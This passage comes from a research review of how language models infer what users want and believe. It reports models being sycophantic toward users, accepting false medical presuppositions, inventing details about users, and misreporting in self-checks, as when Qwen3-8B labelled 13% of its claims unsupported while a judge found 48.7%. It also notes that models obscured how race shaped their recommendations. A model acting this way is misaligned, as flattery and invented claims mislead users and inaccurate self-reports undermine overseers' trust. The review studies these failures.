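| Ordinary conversations with chatbots | 2% | 0.21 | 0.74 |

"Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase for each of the first three datasets, appearing in 12–16% of descriptions. For the Reddit posts, the figure was 28% for GPT-4o and 27% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the ordinary conversations, the most common phrases included "creative writing".

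The scores suggest less strongly than the phrase counts that models assume users want validation. Models rated the people asking for personal advice as wanting information more than validation, and the Reddit posters as wanting both about equally. A high validation score may also be correct, since some people who ask whether they were in the wrong hope to hear that they weren't. The results show which intentions models readily name, but not how often models misjudge what users want.

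The same uncertainty affects a smaller test on eight long conversations with people whom chatbots had drawn into delusions. As the conversations went on, GPT-4o and Gemini gave higher scores to the six assumptions that the researchers linked to sycophancy, but Meta's Llama-70B gave lower ones. The rise could mean that the models increasingly misjudged these users, or that the users really did want more companionship and support.

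### Comparison with human readers

Cheng and colleagues checked both forms on 90 messages, 15 from each dataset. For the open form, they had each model list ten descriptions of the user, from most to least likely. Crowd workers then saw the first, fifth and tenth in random order and chose the best. For every model, they chose the top description more than 40% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance, although the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. On average, the workers rated the accuracy of their chosen description 4.3 out of 5 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for Gemini and Llama-70B.

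This was a hard test because all three descriptions were on topic and plausible. A model's first guess was often not the one a human reader preferred, even when the reader thought the chosen description was fairly accurate.

For the scored form, three annotators rated each message on the same nine assumptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with the models' scores using AUC. For the assumption that the user is seeking emotional support, for example, AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a message the annotators thought was seeking support than to one they thought was not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The largest models averaged about 0.72.

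Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the assumption. The three largest models scored between 0.90 and 0.92 for emotional support, but only 0.60 to 0.69 for whether the user wanted an objective view. They were good at recognising messages that sound emotional but much worse at recognising who wanted a frank opinion, and a person can be upset and still want one.

Human readers also differ about intentions. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, studied programs that decide whether a request to a chatbot is harmful. This often depends on intention, because someone may disguise a dangerous request as fiction, while a harmless one may contain alarming words. Annotators read 1,275 difficult prompts and wrote a sentence about what each user was trying to achieve. Two annotators' sentences about the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.62 on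 an embedding measure. Sentences by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, had a similarity of 0.50 to the annotators'. The annotators saw only the prompts, so they too may have misunderstood the users.

### Probes and steering

A model could describe a user as seeking validation even if that description had no connection to its reply. Cheng and colleagues therefore looked for parts of the models' internal processing that corresponded to these assumptions, and changed those parts to see whether the replies changed too.

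As a model reads a message, it represents each token at each stage of processing as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers averaged the hidden states for each message and adjusted the weights until the total came close to the score a model had given for one assumption, such as that the user wants emotional support. They trained 63 probes on two Llama models using about 10,000 messages. On the larger model, the probes accounted for 64% of the variation in the scores on average, and 91% for emotional support.

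The weights also show which way to push the hidden state to raise or lower the predicted score. Steering does this while the model is writing its reply:

steered state = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state, v is the list of weights, and α sets the strength and direction of the change to h. In a simplified example with two numbers, if h is (2, 1), v is (0.5, −1) and α is 2, the steered state is (3, −1), and the probe's total rises from 0 to 2.5. If α is negative, the total falls. The user's message is the same in both cases.

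An automated judge then scored the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of social sycophancy. The table shows how the scores changed as the researchers strengthened each group of assumptions. The last column leaves out the assumption that the user wants an objective view.

| Kind of sycophancy | What the judge looked for | Six assumptions expected to increase it | Wanting information or practical help |
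|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Affirming the user's feelings | Increased | Decreased |
| Indirectness | Making suggestions instead of clear statements | Increased | No significant change |
| Framing | Accepting the user's premises | No consistent change | Decreased slightly |

The results were clearest for validation, which fell with all seven probes when the assumption that the user wants information was strengthened. Strengthening the assumption that the user wants practical help had a less reliable effect. It significantly increased validation with two probes and decreased it with two others. Framing, the kind that matters most when a user's argument rests on a doubtful premise, changed least. Steering can therefore make a reply much less comforting but still leave the user's premise almost unchallenged.

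Strengthening the assumption that the user wants an objective view made replies more indirect, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and so more direct. This seems plausible, because a balanced answer often includes the hedging that the judge counted as indirect. A user who asks for objectivity may want a clear, impartial verdict, which a list of considerations on both sides would not give her.

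Steering had weak, inconsistent effects on trivia and the cancer questions. Cheng and colleagues point out that steering can't supply knowledge a model lacks. Strengthening the assumption of objectivity made the results slightly worse on both.

### Whether stated assumptions explain the answers

The steering results show that changing the hidden state along these directions changes the reply, but it is less clear that the directions represent assumptions about the user. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may have picked up features of language that tend to accompany an assumption, or that an unidentified factor may influence both the assumption and the reply. A message full of words like "hurt" and "worried" could push a model towards a comforting style even if the model did not represent what the user wants.

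Some of their evidence favours the stronger interpretation. When they added "Assume the user is seeking emotional support" to a message, the probe's score was higher than when they added the negated sentence. All but two of the probes showed a significant difference of this kind. They also trained probes directly on sycophancy, which could reduce it too, but at worst these cut an automated measure of overall answer quality by more than half, compared with about 10% for the assumption probes. Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that assumptions are a step on the way to sycophantic replies.

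Other results suggest caution in treating a model's stated assumptions as accurate reports of what steering changes. If they were accurate, steering should change them too. When the researchers asked steered models for their assumptions again, the answers shifted in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama model and only 15 of 36 on the smaller one. Asking can also affect the reply, since models that first stated their assumptions were sometimes more sycophantic than models that simply answered. A stated assumption may therefore be partly a product of the question. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether such statements accurately describe what happens inside a model. A line such as "I assume you want reassurance" is still useful to a user because she can correct it, even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model produced its reply.

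### What people expect from a chatbot

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people expect the same kind of support from a chatbot as from another person. Crowd workers read a question and chose between informational support, esteem support (such as reassurance) and emotional support (such as empathy). The questions were 50 posts from the Reddit forum and 48 that GPT-4o had written to hint at a wish for validation, such as "This idea isn't dumb, right?" The table shows how often the workers chose esteem or emotional support.

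| Questions | From a human | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Written to hint at a wish for validation | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

The researchers call this difference the human-AI expectation gap. They argue that models learn from conversations between people, where "I didn't mess that up, did I?" is usually a request for comfort, and don't adjust when a user asks a model the same question. They did not test this explanation by comparing models with different training. Another possible explanation is that training on people's ratings rewards comforting replies.

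If a model treated all 48 questions as requests for esteem or emotional support, it would be wrong about 42% of the time according to the workers' answers about AI, and 6% of the time according to their answers about humans. The assumption is therefore much riskier for AI than for humans, though it would still be right more than half the time.

The two groups of workers also answered different questions. One group imagined asking an AI system the question and said what support they would *expect*. The other judged what support the asker was *seeking*. A person who doubts that a chatbot can comfort her may expect information from it but still hope for comfort. In a further experiment, the researchers matched the tasks more closely, asking annotators about the author of either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". The annotators again thought people writing to an AI wanted more information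 and practical help. But in all of these experiments, people either imagined asking or interpreted a stranger's words, and nobody consulted the people who wrote the Reddit posts.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) gives more direct evidence of what users want. In the study, 228 people described a situation in their own lives and said what support they wanted from AI and from people close to them. They wanted much more emotional and esteem support from people (differences of 0.77 and 0.64 standard deviations), but about the same amount of information from both. This supports one half of the expectation gap, that people look to AI for less comfort, but not the other half, that they look to it for more information.

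Averages like these may not describe people who choose to take a personal problem to a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants who chose to share an emotional experience with an AI thought a human would give only slightly better emotional support, and expected better advice from the AI. Those who chose a human expected a human to be better at both. Some users go to a chatbot to avoid unquestioning support. One woman interviewed for *From Content to Strategy* (2026) said her female friends almost always took her side, and that she wanted "an objective third-party perspective".

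The forum people choose to post in can also indicate what they want. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected 2,991 Reddit posts from forums for venting and forums for advice. They left out any post that contained words such as "venting" or "advice", then had GPT-5.6, a much newer model than those Cheng and colleagues tested, reply to each one. Replies to posts from the venting forums were 0.58 standard deviations more soothing than replies to posts from the advice forums. They also agreed more with the poster's account of what had happened and who was to blame, by 0.31 standard deviations. This second difference shrank to 0.23 when the researchers controlled for the length, topic and emotional tone of the posts.

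The model thus adapted to a difference in purpose that the writers had shown by their choice of forum. But people who vent want someone to listen, not necessarily someone to agree that their sister is selfish. Chi and colleagues found that soothing and agreement were almost independent, so a model can offer one without the other. When they told the model to act as a close friend, it agreed more than it did with no instruction, and when they told it to act as a therapist, it agreed less. Both instructions made it more soothing. Whoever writes such an instruction can therefore change how a model treats a user's account without knowing anything about the user.

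### Accepting a false belief

Suppose a cat owner asks a model, "Declawing only trims the nail, so how soon can my cat go out again?" Declawing actually removes the last bone of each toe. If the model replies "the same afternoon", it accepts a false belief that the owner has expressed. If it replies that he evidently cares more about his sofa than his cat, it attributes to him a value he hasn't expressed and may not hold. A vet could correct the first mistake, but only the owner can say whether the model is wrong about his values.

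Because a belief is false, a model can also fail to recognise that a user holds it. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises research on this problem. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* later tested nine models with 18 ways of expressing a belief, and found that the problem was much smaller or absent with some of these wordings. The best reply acknowledges the user's belief and tells them that it is false.

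The neighbour's belief about the nail is a false presupposition, something false that his question takes for granted. In conversation, people usually let presuppositions pass. If a colleague says she has to collect her sister from the station, nobody asks her to prove that she has a sister. Linguists call this accommodation. *Accommodation and epistemic vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses the concept to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. According to the paper, models treat the user as a reliable source by default, and prompts that weaken this assumption reduce sycophancy.

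The cancer questions in Cheng and colleagues' experiments come from *Cancer-Myth*, for which Zhu, Chen and colleagues compiled 585 questions with false presuppositions and had experts verify them. In one, a woman says that her husband has early-stage rectal cancer and asks how soon they can travel after his colostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel through an opening in the abdomen. Her false belief is presumably that he must have a colostomy, since doctors can often treat early-stage rectal cancer without one. Gemini gave high scores to the assumptions that she wanted facts and guidance, which seem correct. But it also gave the maximum score of 1.0 to the assumption that she was right, and called her premise "completely reasonable". A model can therefore identify what a user wants and still accept the mistake in her question.

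Zhu and colleagues designed difficult questions containing false presuppositions, and none of the models they tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, corrected more than 43% of the presuppositions. The rate may be higher for ordinary patients' questions. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Misconceptions in Multi-Turn Medical Conversations* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) used real exchanges between patients and physicians. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku corrected about 85% of the false presuppositions in patients' first questions, but only about half by the second follow-up question. Replacing the models' earlier answers with a physician's improved their later ones, so much of the decline came from the models' own errors.

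*MedRedFlag* (2026) scores whether a reply corrects a false belief separately from whether it goes along with that belief, because a reply can do both. For example, a model could tell the woman that her husband may not need a colostomy and then give her a timetable for travelling after one. That reply would count as both addressing her assumption and accommodating it.

Models also accept more false claims when users state them more forcefully. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests at five levels, from a neutral question to a demand for an article that cites evidence for the claim. Models that reason before answering failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims overall, and 37–70% at the strongest level. The researchers suggest that models may assume such users want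 agreement, which would make this partly a mistake about intention. But the researchers themselves treat the demand for an article as evidence that the user believes the claim, when someone preparing for a debate might make the same demand without believing it.

Telling models to look for false presuppositions can make them report ones that aren't there. Zhu and colleagues used an optimised warning prompt to raise the correction rate from 43% to 80%, but the model also reported false presuppositions in 41% of 150 questions that physicians had confirmed contained none. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 patients' questions contain a false presupposition. At these rates, the prompt would raise the number of corrections from 43 to 80, but the model would also attribute a mistake to the patient in 369 of the 900 sound questions. *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*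 (2026) traces a similar problem in other systems to weak fact-checking, which too often rejects a presupposition merely because the system can't prove it.

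## How often models assert unsupported things about a user

Many chat assistants now save facts about their users and draw on them in later replies, and they can easily add things the user never told them. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) calls this over-inference and introduces a test, MirageBench, to measure it. A claim about a user is an over-inference if it goes beyond what the user's statements support, even if it is true.

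MirageBench uses 150 invented users, or personas. Each has a profile of 15 attributes, such as age, diet and relationship status, but the model sees only three facts in the persona's own words. These usually reveal an occupation and one or two hobbies. The model is told to use the facts and to "be specific and personalized". It performs six tasks: writing a dating profile, planning a weekend in an unfamiliar city, writing a letter of recommendation, choosing a $100 birthday present, describing the user's home, and saying what stresses the user most.

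Twelve models did all six tasks for every persona. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged the replies. It found 143,616 claims about the personas, or about 13 per reply, and put each into one of four categories.

One persona, Alex Chen, mentioned being a software engineer at a Seattle startup, having an amazing rock-climbing trip the previous weekend, and owning a cat called Pixel that had knocked over the morning coffee. The table classifies four claims about Alex.

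| Claim | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user enjoys rock climbing. | Grounded | Alex said so. |
| The user lives in or near Seattle. | Reasonable | It follows from the job by one step of common sense. |
| The user's apartment has a modern and functional design. | Stereotype | It relies on a general idea of software engineers. |
| The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure. | Fabricated | None of the three facts concerns relationships. |

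The second claim is made up for this example, and the others come from the paper. Stereotype and fabricated claims both count as over-inference:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) ÷ all claims

The rate for these four claims is (1 + 1) ÷ 4, or 50%.

### Results by model, task and persona

The last column of this table shows the rate that each model reported when it checked its own replies.

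| Model | Grounded | Stereotype | Fabricated | Over-inference | Self-reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.6% | 9.3% | 39.4% | 48.7% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 45.4% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.6% | 7.1% | 38.0% | 45.1% | 20.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 25.5% | 10.3% | 34.3% | 44.6% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 23.7% | 11.8% | 32.7% | 44.5% | 45.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.9% | 12.5% | 30.6% | 43.1% | 58.2% |
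| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.9% | 12.8% | 28.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0% | 12.2% | 28.0% | 40.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6% | 9.4% | 29.0% | 38.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 30.9% | 8.6% | 29.0% | 37.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25.9% | 10.7% | 24.7% | 35.4% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.9% | 11.3% | 23.8% | 35.1% | 43.2% |
| Average | 25.9% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 41.6% | 40.1% |

Every model's rate of unsupported claims was between 35% and 49%. Fabricated claims were about three times as common as stereotypes, so the unsupported details mostly didn't rely on an obvious association with a group. About a quarter of all claims were grounded, and a third were reasonable inferences.

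A model with a low rate of unsupported claims can still make many of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate but made about 4,500 unsupported claims. GPT-5.4 nano had a slightly higher rate but made only about 2,900, because its replies contained fewer claims overall.

The task made more difference than the model.

| Task | Over-inference | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
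| Describe the user's home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| Main source of stress | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend itinerary | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| Birthday present | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

A model can choose a present from what the user has said, such as a chalk bag for a climber. The facts contain almost nothing about the user's home, so in the task about the home the models often relied on the user's occupation. That task had the highest share of stereotypes. Letters of recommendation had few stereotypes but the most fabrication, because such letters normally describe achievements and the models invented some, such as having "mentored junior colleagues".

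Sun and colleagues also divided the personas into three groups of 50. Stereotypical personas fit common expectations, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga. Counter-stereotypical personas defy them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting. The rest are neutral. The over-inference rate was 44.8% for stereotypical personas, 37.0% for counter-stereotypical ones and 43.9% for neutral ones. All 12 models had a higher rate for stereotypical personas than for counter-stereotypical ones, by 4.0 to 10.5 percentage points.

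An unusual combination of facts may give a model less to generalise from. Many people can easily picture a kindergarten teacher, but not one who knits and has just lifted 500 pounds. The neutral group's rate was almost as high as the stereotypical group's, which suggests that models over-infer less about unusual people rather than more about typical ones. But the models didn't necessarily describe unusual people more accurately, because a stereotype is more likely to be false of someone who defies it.

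### Unsupported claims and false claims

Alex's full profile includes a love of science fiction. If a model guessed this from Alex's job, the judge would count the guess as a stereotype even though it is true. The inference that Alex lives near Seattle is reasonable, but it would be false if Alex worked remotely from Ohio. The over-inference rate could therefore be higher or lower than the misattribution rate.

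The judge also compared each claim with the persona's full profile and marked it correct, incorrect, partially correct or unverifiable, which comes closer to measuring misattribution. Sun and colleagues don't report these results for the six tasks. They report only that when models had to list what they could infer from the three facts, between 0.7% and 4.6% of the claims were incorrect.

They contrast these low figures with the over-inference rates, which are 38.6 points higher on average, and conclude that models are more cautious when asked directly what they can infer. They may be right, but the low figures count false claims and the over-inference rates count unsupported ones. The lists might also include the three facts, which would lower the error rate just as including stated points would have lowered Chittleborough's. Even the missing figures would not amount to author confirmation,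 because an invented persona can't answer questions and a profile with 15 attributes can't show whether somebody has mentored junior colleagues.

Some of the tasks also require the model to invent details. One asked it to describe what it *thinks* the user's home looks like, and another asked for a letter and ended with "Make it convincing". The judge was told to count unsupported claims even if the task called for them. It also counted guesses presented as guesses, such as a statement that a software engineer's apartment "probably" has a modern design. When a persona asked for a weekend itinerary, the judge counted the claim that the user was planning a weekend trip as fabricated because none of the three facts mentioned travel, although most people would consider the request itself good evidence of a trip. Sun and colleagues accept that the rate is an upper bound for tasks like this.

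Models make unsupported inferences about users much less often when they give ordinary advice. In *The Severance Problem*, Litvak and Liu (2026) gave five models 30 requests for advice, such as how to start training for a marathon, on behalf of ten invented users. A judge checked the replies for fabricated information. The models fabricated something in 0–1% of replies when they had only the request, and in 3.7–11.7% when they also had a memory containing facts about the user. Having facts about a user thus seems to lead models to invent more. These are shares of replies, whereas the MirageBench rates are shares of claims. An average MirageBench reply contained more than five unsupported claims, so comparing the percentages directly understates the gap, although Litvak and Liu's judge used a stricter definition of an error.

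MirageBench also provides little evidence about how models fill in arguments. Its claims are mostly biographical, and none of the personas gave a reason for an opinion. A model that invents a minimalist apartment for Alex won't necessarily invent a principle about animals' instincts for the cat commenter. An argument leaves a particular gap to fill, while a request to describe someone's home lets the model add almost anything. The task about stress, with a rate of 39.8%, comes closest to the user's inner life, but it concerns worries rather than premises.

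### How reliable the judge was

Sun and colleagues had one human annotator label 400 claims, 100 from each of the judge's categories, without seeing the judge's answers. The annotator and the judge chose the same category for 359 claims, or 89.75%. Some of this agreement could be luck. Since a quarter of the sample came from each of the judge's categories, an annotator who labelled the claims at random would match the judge 25% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

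kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.8975 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25) = 0.863

On the simpler question of whether a claim was an over-inference, the two agreed 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. That is much higher than the 0.42 that Boltužić and Šnajder's annotators reached when they sorted premises into facts, values and policies, presumably because comparing a claim with three short sentences is easier than classifying a premise.

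The judge was slightly more lenient than the annotator. The annotator found 14 of the 100 claims that the judge had called reasonable to be unsupported, but accepted only six of the 200 that the judge had called stereotypes or fabrications. If this pattern held for all the claims, the annotator's average over-inference rate would be about 45.5%, compared with the judge's 41.6%. A different annotator might have been more lenient than the judge, since people disagree about which inferences are common sense.

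The judge and the annotator disagreed most often about whether an unsupported claim was a stereotype or a fabrication. One persona had mentioned knitting, a rare parrot and improvising on the piano, and a model claimed the person drank coffee in coffee houses. The judge called that a stereotype, and the annotator called it a fabrication. Such disagreements don't affect the over-inference rate, but they make the split between 10.5% and 31.1% less certain than the total.

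The judge also came from the same family as Claude Opus 4.6, which had the second-lowest rate. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Claude and GPT judges tend to give higher scores to models from their own family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's answers to medical questions 1.27 places higher than other judges did, although this average includes judges ranking their own answers. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no such preference in a test with Llama, Qwen and Sarvam models. Any such bias in MirageBench could have improved Claude's ranking, but it would hardly have changed the average, which is 42.2% for the other 11 models.

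### Models checking their own claims

After each reply, Sun and colleagues prompted the model that wrote it to list its claims about the user and sort them into the same four categories. The average over-inference rate was 40.1% by the models' own classifications and 41.6% by the judge's, but for some models the two rates were far apart. Qwen3-8B had the lowest rate by its own classifications, 13.0%, and the highest by the judge's, 48.7%. Kimi K2.5's rate was 58.2% by its own classifications and 43.1% by the judge's.

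Across the 12 models, those that reported the least over-inference tended to be the ones the judge rated worst. The Spearman correlation between the self-reported and judged rates was −0.60, on a scale from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so the data are also compatible with no relationship. Much of the correlation comes from Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o mini, the two models that under-reported most. Without them, it weakens to −0.33.

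This is probably because models differ in how strictly they label claims. A model that labels almost every claim a reasonable inference will report little over-inference, even if many of its claims are unsupported. Low self-reported over-inference is therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another.

Self-checks were more useful for comparing replies from the same model. The researchers used the judge's ratings to divide each model's replies into those with more over-inference than usual and those with less, then used AUC to measure how well the model's own figures could be used to distinguish the two groups. The scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and eight of the 12 models scored 0.75 or more. Some of this success may only reflect differences between tasks, since a model could do fairly well by always reporting more over-inference when it described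 a home than when it chose a present. The test also compared whole replies, not single claims, because the models and the judge had divided the replies into claims differently. GPT-5.5 found about 34 claims in an average reply of its own, while the judge found 12. A good score therefore doesn't show that a model can identify which of its claims about a user are unsupported.

### What models store about users

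An unsupported claim can do more harm if the assistant saves it and treats it as a fact in later conversations. Sun and colleagues ran a small pilot in which models received eight messages from a persona and updated a written memory after each. GPT-5.5's memory held an average of 18.5 inferred attributes after the first message and 125 after the eighth. GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 also ended with more than 100. GPT-5.4 nano stayed at about 15 because it replaced most of its entries each time.

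The five models whose memories grew fastest removed at most 5% of their entries per message. The researchers found no case of a model withdrawing an inference because a later message contradicted it. For example, GPT-5.5 recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" after one persona's second message, and kept that entry even after the persona described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

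The pilot used only two personas and counted inferred attributes without checking which were reasonable. The growth in the memories is unsurprising, because the models were instructed to keep each entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. A person would also infer more about a stranger from eight messages than from one. The models' failure to drop contradicted entries is more worrying than the growth, but it needs a larger test.

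ChatGPT's memories of real users appear to be more faithful. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 memory entries from people who had donated their ChatGPT histories. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the entries without being explicitly asked. GPT-4o compared the entries with each user's history and rated 77% as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. The unsupported share is probably too high, because some entries came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see.

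One user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved the memory "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this memory as weakly supported. It is probably true, but the user might have been making a playlist for a friend. A model could make the same mistake with opinions, for example by saving that a user opposes declawing cats when they only asked for arguments against it.

Dash and colleagues also found that 52% of the entries described something about the user's mind, such as a desire, an intention or a belief. One described the user as afraid of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Such memories could help a model choose the right implicit premise for a user, but could also lead it to repeat a wrong one.

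Of the ChatGPT entries, 9% had weak support or none, far below MirageBench's 41.6%. This is largely because ChatGPT was recording what users had told it, while the models in MirageBench were writing about people they knew almost nothing about.

Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, found a higher rate of unsupported memories. They audited 400 memories that automated systems had written from two collections of long conversations, and 17–21% remained unsupported even after a search through the earlier conversation for evidence. One example they give is "The user moved to Boston because of the new job". The user may have mentioned both the move and the job but never said that one led to the other. Such mistakes are hard to notice because each half of the memory is true. When three models had to decide which memories to keep, they kept 59–89% of the unsupported ones.

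### Stereotypes about users

MirageBench counts only stereotypes that appear in a reply, but a model's internal representation of a user can also be stereotyped. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, studied this in three small models. They wrote conversations in which a user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits associated with a group. They then trained probes, like those Cheng and colleagues used for users' intentions, to read the user's apparent age, gender, race and social class from the models' hidden states.

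The probe for Google's Gemma classified 98.8% of users as Asian after conversations with stereotypically Asian content, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Yet when users asked questions such as "What is my race?", no model named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of its answers. The assumption was easier to see in other requests. After one of the conversations with Asian content, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival from "my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

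In another set of conversations, users stated their identity at the start and then mentioned interests associated with a different group. This comes closer to measuring misattribution, because the users had already given the right answer. Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma named the stereotyped gender in an additional 7.8–26.3% of its answers to indirect questions.

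*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wu and Le, 2026) tested five models with pairs of conversations that differed only in cues such as slang or a mention of Kwanzaa, an African American holiday. The cues were associated with nine groups, and each model's film recommendations changed significantly for four to seven of them. Cues associated with Black users and with children affected all five models, while cues associated with White users affected none.

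In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked popular chatbots to recommend universities and neighbourhoods. Recommendations for White users barely differed from those for users who gave no sign of their race. One explanation is that the models assume a White user by default.

Their results also include some of the clearest examples of models attributing values and preferences to users. Some requests differed only in dialect, and the users all had similar test scores and the same concern about cost. The models still emphasised lenient admissions more for Hispanic users and part-time work more for Black users. When users stated their race, the models more often described neighbourhoods as politically progressive for Black users and moderate for White users. A model that recommends a progressive area to someone who has not mentioned politics is attributing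 a political preference to them. When users asked whether their race had influenced the recommendations, the models' answers tended to obscure the influence.

These studies support MirageBench's finding that models use stereotypes to fill gaps, but they may exaggerate how often it happens in real conversations. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, law, politics and medicine to real people's conversations with language models. The average salary recommendation differed by at most $882.70 between demographic groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. The topic of the earlier conversation predicted the answers better than the user's identity did. For example, Llama recommended higher salaries to users who had discussed luxury travel than to those who had discussed a tight budget. Llama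 may have assumed something about their wealth, or the earlier talk of money may have influenced the number without any assumption about the user.

The real conversations also contained much weaker clues to identity. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess seven characteristics of each user. Only its guesses about gender and English proficiency were better than always choosing the most common answer. It also tended to guess common answers, such as male, aged 18 to 34 and a native English speaker.

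The way a study signals identity can also change its results. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit statements across 14.8 million prompts. The models' answers changed in almost the same way for Black and White users when the type of signal was the same, with a correlation of 0.98. Different types of signal for the same group had less consistent effects, with a correlation of only 0.66. A result found using dialect may therefore not hold for the same people when they write in standard English.

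MirageBench resembles the constructed conversations more than the real ones, because each persona's three facts are chosen to reveal an occupation and little else. Real users' messages may not suggest a stereotype as clearly, in which case a rate of 10.5% would be too high for them. But a model with few clues can still assume that the user is typical. Kimi tends to choose the most common answer, which works well for young men who are native English speakers, so most of its mistakes are about other users.

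## What users say about the values and traits attributed to them

Only the user can confirm that she holds a belief attributed to her, although a judge can decide whether the claim goes beyond what she said. No published study appears to have shown people the premises a model supplied for their own arguments and asked whether they believed them. Feng and Hunter relied on a solver, and Chakrabarty and colleagues relied on crowd workers, rather than on the people who wrote the arguments. Chittleborough's interviews with five students come closest, but human readers supplied the assumptions in that study.

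The closest experiment with language models had people approve whole paragraphs. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) gave 1,501 people in the UK three political proposals each, such as compulsory Covid-19 vaccination. For each proposal, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then received either the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and wrote a new paragraph for them, which they had to edit until it reflected their opinion.

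When a model receives only a writer's rating, such as 80 out of 100 for compulsory vaccination, it has to supply every reason in the paragraph it writes. Yet writers edited fewer than 30% of the paragraphs that came from ratings and 23% of all the paragraphs, and most of the edits were minor. Writers preferred the model's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and about half the time they said this was because it reflected their opinion better.

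These figures show that writers were willing to be represented by the text, but they are weak evidence that the writers had thought of the reasons in it. A writer could leave a reason in place because it sounded good or because editing was a chore. Writers had already listed their own reasons, but the researchers didn't count how many of the model's reasons were among them because they were studying how readers perceive writers. Readers thought the AI-assisted paragraphs expressed more extreme opinions, which most writers said they did not want. In a second experiment, warning writers about such changes had no reliable effect on how often they edited the paragraphs or preferred them.

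Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, used a simpler check in an experiment on political conversation. 1,983 Americans described their position on an issue, and GPT-4.1 summarised it. Participants could correct the summary before discussing the issue with a chatbot. The same procedure could include a question about unstated premises, but confirming a summary is easier than answering such a question because people only have to recognise what they have just written.

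### Values inferred from a month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a model could infer people's values from small talk, and asked those people to judge the results. They call their method the Value-Alignment Perception Toolkit (VAPT). Twenty participants, mostly in their early twenties, chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to behave like a good friend, and they did not mention values. Participants sent it an average of 159 messages each, on subjects from rodeos to burnout.

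They also completed a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures 19 values with three statements each. One statement is "It is important to them that their country is secure and stable." Participants scored each of the 57 statements from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). Some people give high scores to everything, so the researchers adjusted the result for each value:

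adjusted score = average for that value − average for all 57 statements

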